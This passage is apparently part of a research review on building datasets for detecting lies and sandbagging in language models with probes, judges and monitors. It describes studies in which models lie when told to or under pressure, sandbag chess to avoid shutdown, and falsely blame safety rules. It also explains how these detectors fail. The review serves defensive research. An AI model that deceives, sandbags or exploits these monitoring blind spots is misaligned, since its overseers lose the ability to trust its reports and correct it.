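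Cooney and colleagues instruct a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They ask it which country a city is in, then ask "did you lie in the last message?" and train a probe on the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer. The examples in which the model sticks to the lie are useful because without them every "no" would come from an honest example. But the researchers discard honest examples in which the model falsely confesses, so every "yes" comes from a dishonest one. Every lie also follows an instruction to lie.

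### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Jayabahu's main experiment isolates aliasing in a game simple enough to record every candidate label. The system prompt gives the model a secret, such as that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the code that matches letters to values changes on every trial so that no letter always stands for the same value.

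If the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, the model should send K to an ally and L to a rival. The truth is 1 in both cases, but the prescribed answer is 1 for the ally and 0 for the rival. A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations where the model is supposed to be honest uses only ally trials, where the truth and the prescribed answer always match. A probe trained to predict the prescribed answer on those trials would use the same data and the same labels, so it would be identical to the truth probe.

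Rival trials separate the two, because there the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Take four rival trials. In two of them the secret is 1 and the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4. In the others the secret is 0 and the scores are 0.3 and 0.9. As a truth probe, it should score the 1s above the 0s, but it does so in only one of the four possible pairs (0.4 against 0.3), for an AUROC of 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the 1s and 0s trade places, every comparison has the opposite result, and the AUROC is 0.75. For any probe trained on ally trials,

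AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

on rival trials. This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does. Measuring it, as Jayabahu did for 751 combinations of model and layer, only confirms that the code works.

A truth probe can score far below chance on lies even when the truth can still be read from the model's activations. In the game, Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, over three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the truth as the label in both, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still encoded the truth, but the ally-only probes ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse.

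Aliasing doesn't determine whether a probe tracks the truth or inverts. Two other models learned to give every rival the same value regardless of the secret, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In every model that showed inversion in the layer-by-layer comparison, the ally-only probe scored 1.000 at some earlier layer and inverted only at layers nearer the output. A builder could therefore get a truth probe or its opposite from the same examples, depending on the layer.

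A second experiment varied the wording of the instruction to lie to rivals. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 15 versions of the instruction and trained a probe on ally trials under one of them. Jayabahu then tested the other 14 with this frozen probe and with a new probe refitted on ally trials under each wording. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if the model had hidden the truth under some wordings, but the frozen probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, yet on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A validation set selected in the same way as the training data therefore could not have shown which probe to trust. Freezing is not always better, however. When Jayabahu moved frozen probes to a version of the game where the model had to work out the secret, one fell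 to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The mixed probe scored perfectly, but the system prompt states the secret, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than anything resembling a belief. Mixed training also used about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for ally-only training. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much separating the labels contributed. The paper gives no AUROCs for the mixed probe on held-out ally trials, which would show whether it works for both roles.

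In the harder version, the model had to compare two quantities to find the secret. A mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation. However, the models Jayabahu tested on this version did not lie reliably. Mixed training also requires labelled lies, and a developer may have none from a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

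The game doesn't show that aliasing caused any published failure, and Jayabahu makes no such claim. For example, Natarajan and colleagues' standard instruction probe scored 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure. Aliasing could explain that score, but the probe could also have learned a different kind of deception from the one in the test.

### Falsehoods told in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, take the question beyond a single game and compare the recipes directly. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for 8,916 responses in all. An automated judge and then a human reviewer kept only questions on which all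 three models gave the true answer as the assistant and clearly contradicted it in character.

Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says by default, when it has no reason to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's comparison with an actor counts against this definition, but von Klinski and colleagues answer that users receive the same false information whether or not the model is acting. A monitor meant to detect false information should use their definition. A probe that instead tracks the flat-earther's beliefs may still classify sincerity correctly.

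In the original dataset, the system prompt alone is enough to identify the label, because every false reply follows a persona's prompt and every true reply follows the assistant's. The shared-persona test removes this clue by placing both replies after the persona's prompt. With a flat-earther persona, one example has the assistant's true answer and the other has the flat-earther's false answer. The true answer is out of character, so it is less likely than the false one and follows the prompt less closely.

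Three further test sets each make the truth run opposite to one suspected confounder:

- Likelihood: the model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points, and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The next wrong answer is then more likely than the right one.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to agree or disagree with her.
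- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, comes in round brackets and breaks the rule, while the wrong answer, 11, follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the shape alone does not give the answer away.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, plus a version of the true/false statement probe adapted to chat. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the main kinds of training pair. An AUROC above 0.5 means that true replies tend to rank above false ones.

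| Training pairs | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest/dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
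| True/false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both replies shared a persona. The drop could have come from inserting replies that the model would not have written in that context. To test this, the researchers put both replies after the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false reply is the unnatural one, and the same probe scored 0.991. The probe evidently works on inserted text as long as the truthful reply is also the expected one.

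On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one scored below chance. These probes tended to give higher truthfulness scores to wrong answers that followed instructions than to right answers that didn't. The exception was a probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 on this test but 0.000 on persona belief.

It is less clear that obedience explains the failures under a shared persona. The probe trained on true and false replies to one prompt had the lowest compliance score, 0.032, but still scored 0.901 under a shared persona. Following a rule about brackets and staying in character may affect the activations differently. The pairs don't fully explain the failures either, because a second probe built from nearly the same honest and dishonest instructions, but with a different fitting method and layer, scored 0.824 under a shared persona, compared with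 0.438 for the probe in the table.

The new probe is trained on plain true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and on questions where obedience requires a false answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The dataset includes both answers and labels them by the facts, so "Yes" is honest and "No" is a lie. The obedient false answer gets more than 99% of the probability that the model assigns to the two options. Because the false answer in these examples is both obedient and more likely, the probe cannot rely on obedience or likelihood to identify the truth. It scored 0.976 under a shared persona.

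Partial versions show how much the added questions contributed. In Llama, the original statement probe scored 0.607 under a shared persona. Reading the token that ends the model's turn instead of the last word of the statement raised this to 0.898, and putting the statements in a chat changed it little. Adding the questions, without new topics, raised it to 0.975 and raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. Most of the improvement on personas in Llama therefore came from the choice of token. The questions seem to have mattered much more in Gemma 4 31B, where the statement probe in chat form scored only 0.215 under a shared persona and the new probe scored 0.988.

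The new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are weak evidence that it detects lies in general. Von Klinski and colleagues identified likelihood and compliance as possible confounders, built training data that separates both from truth, and then tested for the same two confounders. As they acknowledge, this made success likely. The persona result is stronger evidence because the training data contained no personas, but truth also conflicts with likelihood and compliance in the shared-persona test. Performance also varied by persona. In Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 but scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

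In Gemma 4, the earlier "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests, scoring 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the replies under their original prompts, but only 0.171 under a shared persona. The researchers infer that there are confounders they have not yet identified, and a test set can't be designed to check for those until someone thinks of them. One possibility is that a model in character answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round might well admit to having lied. Nora's private opinion would not reveal this, because her prompt doesn't ask the model to speak as a believer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

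### Which of two aliased features a probe learns

If two features separate the training examples equally well, a probe could in principle use either or a mixture of both. In August 2026, researchers set up 1,326 tests to see which feature a classifier learns in such cases. In one, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, which it could do by language or by subject. They then used Spanish prose and English code to check which feature it had learned. The tests drew on 37 features, including tone, grammar, capital letters and whether a passage made false claims.

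The researchers gave each feature a strength, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicted how firmly a classifier would favour the stronger feature. For pairs not used to calculate the strengths, this correctly predicted the favoured feature 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. The language of a passage was among the strongest features. False claims, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest, so a probe trained on data where one of them coincides with a difference in style will usually learn the style.

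For probes, there is a simple approximate reason. Let the vector *a* be the shift in the average activation when a passage is false, and *b* the shift when it is in Spanish, with −*a* and −*b* for true and English passages. If the false training examples are all in Spanish and the true ones all in English, the class averages are *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, and a heavily penalised linear probe points roughly along *a* + *b*. A false passage in English has an average activation of *a* − *b*, so its score is

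(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|²

The score is positive only if falsehood shifts the activation further than Spanish does, and only then does the probe classify the passage as false. If Spanish shifts it three times as far, the score is proportional to 1 − 9 = −8, and the probe classifies the false passage as true. Holstege and colleagues found the same bias toward large differences in their simulation, although here the two features predict the label equally well. This bias might also explain why Jayabahu's ally-only probes read the secret correctly in the middle layers but gave inverted readings near the output, if the prescribed answer shifts the activations most where the model is about to give it.

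Making the weaker feature more blatant hardly helped the probes. Rewriting passages so that, for instance, every sentence was an outrageous falsehood changed which feature the probe learned in only one of 663 cases. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often steered fine-tuned models towards it but barely affected probes. Adding examples that broke the correlation helped more. When one of the two missing combinations was added to the training data with the intended label, the classifier got the other right for 69% of pairs. The failures were mostly in safety-related behaviours such as lying, and they occurred where the competing feature was much stronger.

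These figures come mainly from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, though the ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. "Lying" meant only that a passage contained a false claim. A model that knowingly deceives someone may produce a larger difference in its activations than one that reads a falsehood.

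## Obtaining responses: instructed lies, spontaneous lies and text from other models

Many of the probes compared so far were trained on text that researchers had inserted. To collect a model's own lies instead, a builder has to get it to lie, and how they do this affects what kind of lies end up in the dataset.

The quickest way to obtain lies is to ask a model for them. For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, got lies from two Llama models by adding a line such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to the system prompt. A judge model then assessed each reply without seeing that line. Some of the replies are theatrical. In one, the model conceals the poor reception of an advertising campaign and includes a nervous smile and a nervous laugh as stage directions. The lies were also about 50 tokens shorter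 than the truthful replies on average, so length partly predicts the label. Instructed lies are probably more blatant than most lies in real use, and a detector trained on them may rely on signs of play-acting.

A prompt can pressure a model to lie without instructing it to. In one setting used by Hopkins and colleagues, the prompt warns a model playing chess that it will be permanently shut down if it exceeds a certain rating. This is meant to provoke sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability. Every model they tested lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, but in less than about 32% of those that tested for sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Unless the builder balances the types of lie, a dataset like this will contain more of the lies that are easiest to provoke.

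A dataset builder can also collect lies that the model tells without being instructed to. These are the most realistic lies, but this method yields the fewest. A judge has to identify each lie, so the dataset omits any that fool the judge. It also over-represents the situations in which the model is prone to lie.

When developers train a model to lie, the style of its lies depends on the training. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, had to deal with one model whose output described Somalia as "a delicious type of pasta".

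Finally, a builder can use existing text from another model. The text has that model's vocabulary, length and formatting, and the monitored model might never have written it.

### Lies from one model, honest text from another

Suppose the shop takes its example lies from the transcripts of an old chatbot, which addressed everyone as "valued guest", and its honest replies from the current one, which never does. A detector trained on these examples can separate the two by the greeting. But the shop only runs the detector on the current chatbot, so it catches almost no lies.

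Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues reported much the same failure in sandbagging detectors in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (2026). They trained probes on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text, so the probes had access to the wording but not to the activations of the model under test. The probes caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when both came from the same model.

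The drop alone doesn't show what the probes had learned, since sandbagging by a single model might simply be harder to detect. A further control compared honest text from one model with honest text from another. A probe that responds only to deception should do no better than chance here, but the probes separated the two with high accuracy, which means they were detecting which model had written the text. That difference is absent when all the text comes from one model. A detector with no useful information flags lies and honest replies at about the same rate, which is close to zero if the threshold keeps false alarms rare.

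This control takes little effort because it doesn't require any lies. Lin and colleagues recommend it for all future work, along with testing on pairs from the same model and controlling for whether the answers are correct.

The advice about correctness comes from a related failure in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The ratings largely tracked whether an answer was wrong, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. Wrong answers can come from either sandbagging or a lack of ability, so if the test set contains few honest mistakes, a monitor that only detects errors will seem to detect sandbagging.

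*Same Question, Different Lies* describes a way to detect sandbagging without training on examples of it. The method compares a model's answers to the same question asked in several forms. A genuine lack of ability should cause the same errors each time, whereas a model that is pretending has to choose where to fail each time, and its choices are inconsistent. In Lin and colleagues' study, this approach caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate.

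The same objection about identity applies to comparisons between whole models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that makes a model report behaviours it has picked up in training. With the add-on, two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag reported sandbagging more often than any model that did not sandbag. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these two models reliably. But the reports could also reflect a training method or style that the two models share, and the researchers could not rule this out because they had no harmless model made in the same way.

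Giving both classes identical replies removes any difference in style, but other clues can remain. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B always says that it doesn't know the answer. For half the questions this was false, because Gemma had answered them correctly in all five attempts. It had failed all five attempts at the other half. Three judge models still separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide. A model's denial of knowledge is false only when it knows the answer, and other models tend to know that answer too. Whether one of the judges could answer a question predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

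### One score for two kinds of lie

A single score can cover very different kinds of lies, even when every reply comes from one model. The test data in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* include some lies that the Llama models told with no added instruction. These made up 271 of the 2,979 lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model. The linear probe's AUROC for all lies together was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger.

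The researchers then scored instructed and spontaneous lies separately. Scenarios in which the model lies without being told to may be unusual in other ways, so they compared each lie only with a truthful reply to the same prompt. The paired AUC is the share of these pairs in which the lie gets the higher score. For instructed lies, it was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, probes trained on text from other sources scored only 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.53 on the larger, while probes trained on the model's own replies scored 0.61 and 0.72.

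The pooled score hid this because it is a weighted average. Provided that both kinds of lie face the same honest replies,

pooled AUROC = share instructed × AUROC on instructed lies + share spontaneous × AUROC on spontaneous lies

Only 4.2% of the larger model's lies were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed at random on spontaneous ones would therefore score 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5, or about 0.98, the same as the reported figure. If nobody tells a chatbot to lie, all its lies are spontaneous, and that detector would score 0.5. (Elsewhere the paper puts the share of uninstructed lies at 27% to 29%. At that share the score would be about 0.86, so the lower counts fit the reported figure better.)

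At its operating threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. A lie can score higher than the truthful reply it is paired with and still go unflagged. In one scenario, an AI system on a social media platform plays down its suppression of news from certain outlets. The deceptive reply scored 0.10 and the truthful one 0.06, both far too low for the detector to flag.

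The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies are subtle. They mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and in several the model discloses the damaging fact almost as plainly as in the truthful reply. In one pair, the model admits in both replies that explosives passed through a checkpoint undetected, and the two scores are within 0.01 of each other. Here the detector may well be right and the label wrong. The instructed and spontaneous lies therefore differ both in whether the model was told to lie and in how blatant the lie is.

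### Transfer in each direction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) comes closer to separating these, because both of its datasets contain fabrications and omissions. Llama 3.1 70B read scenarios that each stated a fact, then answered a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave it an incentive to mislead, and a judge model sorted the replies. The table shows how well linear probes separated deceptive replies from honest ones, measured by AUROC.

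| Trained on | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies lost almost no performance when tested on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.063 lower on spontaneous lies than a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The difference was much larger when probes had to identify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed replies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous replies correctly identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

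Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave fainter traces, so a probe that can find them can easily find obvious ones. Another suggestion is that the judge's noisier labels kept the probe from relying on quirks of one setting. A further reason is that the prompt reveals the label in the instructed data but reveals little about it in the spontaneous data, where lies and honest replies follow the same kind of prompt. Probes that read only the last token of the prompt scored just 0.604 on the spontaneous data.

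Even so, the signal from the instruction was useful for detecting spontaneous deception. The probe that scored 0.918 was trained on the last token of the instructed prompts, before the model had written anything, and then applied to spontaneous replies. What the model computes when told to deceive evidently overlaps with what it computes when it deceives unprompted. Luikham also subtracted the instructed direction from the activations as the model answered. This turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with an average of 35% for random directions, though the test covered only a few scenarios.

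Luikham's score of 0.918 is much higher than the paired AUCs of 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies in the FAR.AI experiment, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Luikham's compares lies with honest replies from other scenarios, so differences between the scenarios can raise the score. It is also the best result from several combinations of token positions, and scenarios written to tempt a model may produce clearer lies. Both comparisons of instructed and spontaneous lies used only Llama models.

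An earlier probe trained on instructed honesty and deception also seemed to transfer well to scenarios such as concealed insider trading, with a reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%.

Lies that come from training seem harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave, for example, as if the user were a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. If these models believe the opposite of what they say, which is difficult to verify, a lie detector should catch the denials. The researchers tested three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies left unflagged. The detectors' median balanced accuracy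 fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained-in lies, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.87–0.93 to 0.62–0.75, so part of the loss in balanced accuracy came from poorly placed thresholds.

For the gender secret, Cooney and colleagues also tried producing the same behaviour with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had caused its decline. The other two detectors stayed near chance, so they performed poorly on this sort of lie even without fine-tuning.

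### Lies in the model's own words

These results suggest training a detector on lies that the monitored model tells in its own words, mostly without being told to lie. Hopkins and colleagues tried this, collecting about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. They checked each lie against the answer the model gave in a neutral context.

Their detectors are fine-tuned language models, not probes. Each is a Google Gemma 3 model trained to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. Each detector was trained on half of the lie types. On those types, AUROC rose from 0.60 before fine-tuning to 0.95. On the types left out of training, it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Neither further training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

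How well the detector transferred to new kinds of lies depended on their superficial similarity to the lies it was trained on. Training on responses in which the model denied one kind of ability helped the detector with chess sandbagging, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is, but training on factual lies did not help it with lies told in a role.

Some published examples suggest why. In the chess example, the honest move follows a prompt that describes a strong player, and the lie follows a threat of shutdown. In another, a star marks an answer option in the dishonest version but not the honest one. If much of the data is like this, a detector can do well within a setting by recognising the pressure. Using the model's own replies ensures that the same model wrote both versions, but it doesn't stop the pressure from predicting the label.

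The labels were uncertain as well. At first, Hopkins and colleagues labelled responses using signs such as whether the model's answer moved towards the user's opinion. Suppose a model picks between A and B at random and says A in the neutral context. When a user then argues for B, the model will say B half the time, and each switch would count as sycophancy even though the user had no influence. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with fuller information, about 25% of the labels changed. The figure was 46% for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own. GPT-5's labels are not fully reliable either. In a check on about ten examples per category, it agreed with a human annotator on all the sycophancy cases but on only 60% of the cases from games.

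The main experiments used GPT-5's labels, and the detectors still failed on new types of lie. Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The model may not be able to inspect the cause of its own answer. If a star leads it to choose an option and it then justifies the choice from the content of the question, it may be inventing a reason without any access to the star's influence. The label would then refer to something the model cannot detect in itself. Consistent with this, models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves.
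- Some of the lies may be reflexes, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had warned. A detector trained on cases where an unsure model agrees with a user may only learn to spot agreement.
- The context may change what the model believes, which the same three researchers had also pointed out. A model playing a company's spokesperson would then be sincere, and the detector would learn to recognise a change of context.

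The evidence for each explanation is indirect. The experiment also can't rule out that a model's own lies make better training data than borrowed ones, because Hopkins and colleagues did not train a matching detector on borrowed lies alone. They also mixed in some text from other sources and some debates in which the system prompt openly told the model to lie. But the results do show that collecting lies from the monitored model is not enough to produce a general lie detector.

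To try to keep the instruction from revealing the label, EleutherAI built a probe by comparing cases where a model obeyed an instruction to lie with cases where it stayed honest under the same instruction. The team trusted this probe only when a transcript involved tool use and contained no factual claims to check. After the competition, it tested five linear probes on a varied collection of deception datasets, and each probe tended to rank lies below honest replies on at least one dataset.

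### Borrowed mistakes in honesty training

An experiment from August 2026 seems to favour text from outside the model. Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied honesty training, in which developers fine-tune a model to admit when it has said something false. They trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which it answers a factual question, is asked whether it lied, and replies truthfully. In the on-policy version, the wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 had made when they asked it each question ten times. The off-policy version used the same questions, but with wrong options that GPT-4.1 had never chosen.

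The researchers then told the models to defend a given answer and conceal any mistake. They measured how much more often each model confessed when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 48 percentage points after off-policy training but only 5 after on-policy training, which was no better than without any training. The off-policy model was also much more willing to reveal a hidden objective. However, it was wrong 48% of the time on factual questions that the original model could answer, compared with 11% for the on-policy model.

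Borrowed text can be better for honesty training without being better for detectors. Honesty training changes the model's behaviour, and it works if the model also learns to confess in new situations. Unnatural wrong answers in the training data may do little to prevent that. A detector doesn't change the model and has to recognise the lies the model tells, so a detector trained on borrowed text can learn to rely on whatever is unnatural about that text.

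"On-policy" also means something different here, because the model's own wrong answers were mistakes, not lies. GPT-4.1 presumably regards an answer it never gives as false, so stating that answer is closer to lying than repeating a mistake it may believe. To test whether belief mattered, Chaurasia and colleagues compared mistakes that the model made in 13% of its attempts on average with mistakes it made in 65%, and found almost no difference. But they could not separate the effect of an answer coming from outside the model from the effect of the model never believing it. They also used only one model, mostly with a single random seed.

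Direct comparisons of detectors do not consistently favour either source. In the FAR.AI experiment, probes trained on the model's own replies did somewhat better on spontaneous lies than probes trained on borrowed text. But the probe in *Telling FIBS*, trained on 163,016 mostly off-policy transcripts, had a median AUROC of 0.94 on Cooney and colleagues' trained-in lies, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe, which was trained on the models' own answers. The newer *Telling FIBS* probe also reads six layers instead of one and was trained on a much wider range of situations, so the source of the text may have had little to do with its success.

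## Filtering and labelling transcripts: which cases get a label at all

After a builder obtains transcripts, someone has to decide which of them show the property. Many transcripts never get a label, because they are too ambiguous or no reviewer sees them. These are often the hardest cases for a detector to classify, so leaving them out tends to raise its test score.

### Dropping the borderline cases

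McKenzie and colleagues dropped some messages because GPT-4o classified them as ambiguous. In one of these, the writer insists on honesty and on disclosing an error, but doesn't say what the error was or whom it might hurt. Any label for that message would be close to a guess, which is a good reason to leave it out of training.

They also left borderline cases out of the test, which is riskier because the operator uses the test to set the threshold. Suppose one in five harmless conversations is borderline, and a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the clear ones and 20% of the borderline ones. Its false-positive rate is 1% on the filtered test data but 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8% in use.

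On the conversations GPT-4o found clear, McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached a mean AUROC of about 0.92, and the best one caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. But people did not always find these conversations clear. When the researchers rated 20 conversations from each test set themselves, two raters agreed 78% of the time on whether the stakes were high or low, and a rater agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. On a set of prompts written to provoke harmful replies, many of which require knowledge of a particular culture, the figures were 58% and 75%.

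Studies that reuse a filtered dataset also miss the cases that were filtered out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a new high-stakes probe on McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages and tests it on 2,984 of their real conversations, so its evaluation also lacks borderline cases.

Some researchers keep only the cases that the monitored model gets right. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) keeps an email in its spam test set only if the monitored model itself leans towards the correct label, spam or legitimate. This filter suits the paper's aim of separating the probe's ability from the model's. But an operator who wants to block spam also needs to know how the probe performs on emails the model gets wrong, and the test leaves all of these out. A probe that reads the model's activations may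 well get the same emails wrong.

When several annotators label each example, a builder can keep only the examples on which most of them agree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) shows what this rule would remove from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. The study had language models label the examples and measured their disagreement by entropy, which ranges from 0 for unanimous labels to 1 for an even split. The most disputed examples include replies that look like refusals but comply, and requests for unsafe content within a hypothetical scenario. People often use hypothetical scenarios to get around a model's safety training, so the rule could remove some of the attacks that a monitor most needs to catch.

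Builders can instead keep the disagreement in the training labels. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, uses the share of annotators who chose a category as the training target, so a text that half of them consider hateful has a target of 0.5. The evaluation uses yes-or-no labels, and a text counts as hateful only if at least 60% of annotators said so. An evenly split text therefore stays in the test set as a negative, and flagging it counts as a false positive.

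A human check of a judge model's labels can also leave out difficult cases. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examines AI agents that blame a safety rule when a tool has failed for some other reason. A judge model sorted the agents' replies, and the researchers removed those it had marked "unknown" before drawing 30 for a person to check. The person agreed with the judge on all 30 but could see its labels, and the sample happened to contain none of the false excuses the study was about. In a second round with the labels hidden, the person and the judge agreed on 29 of 32.

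In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), two people labelled 98 items that a classifier had also labelled. The researchers accepted the label where all three agreed and sent the other 15 items to an adjudicator, so any error that the classifier shared with both people went uncorrected. The adjudicator did not see anyone's labels, but the classifier had still influenced which items entered the sample and which were adjudicated. The researchers therefore decline to call their final labels independent of the classifier.

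### Labels only for what someone noticed

Suppose the shop deploys its lie detector and asks reviewers to label only the conversations it flags. A lie that scores too low to be flagged never gets a label, so it never counts as a miss. Recall calculated from these labels is 100%, however many lies the detector misses.

Customer complaints have a similar gap. A customer who is falsely told that the refund deadline has passed will probably accept it, so complaints mostly concern lies that customers can spot, which may also be easier for a detector to find. People who submit attacks in a red-team exercise, where volunteers or staff try to make a model misbehave, are also self-selected. They submit the attacks they know how to write, and if the organisers accept only successful ones, the dataset will contain none that the existing safeguards stopped.

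In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a deployed mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A separate classifier monitors users' messages for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. To look for cases the classifier had missed, they ran a language-model judge four times on each of 20,000 conversations. The judge flagged 800, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources by itself.

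Stamatis and colleagues report the remaining three cases as a failure rate of 0.38%, which is three out of the 800 flagged conversations. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800, and did not review the 456 that the classifier had caught. Among flagged conversations with a real risk, the failure rate is between 0.56% (if all 456 had a real risk) and 3.75% (if none did).

These figures exclude any conversation that both the classifier and the judge missed. Clinicians therefore also reviewed 600 random conversations, without seeing either system's verdict, and found six with a risk. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall extends down to 54%. When a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Here that limit is 0.5%,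 or up to 100 of the 20,000 conversations.

The random sample also gives a rough idea of the classifier's recall, which Stamatis and colleagues do not estimate. Six cases in 600 suggest about 200 in the full set. The classifier missed at least 80, so its recall would be at most about 60%. But the true number of cases could be above 400, in which case recall could be as high as 80%.

The missed cases were not a random subset. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed later messages written only in this code, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly. The data also come only from users who agreed to share their conversations for research, and Stamatis and colleagues note that these users may differ from others in distress, trust or engagement.

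*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the general problem using the example of bail. We find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. The judge may also notice something that isn't in the records, such as a relative who promises to help. Released defendants who look risky on paper may therefore be safer than jailed defendants with identical records, so their outcomes are a poor guide to what the jailed defendants would have done. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in current AI evaluation, where the data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve".

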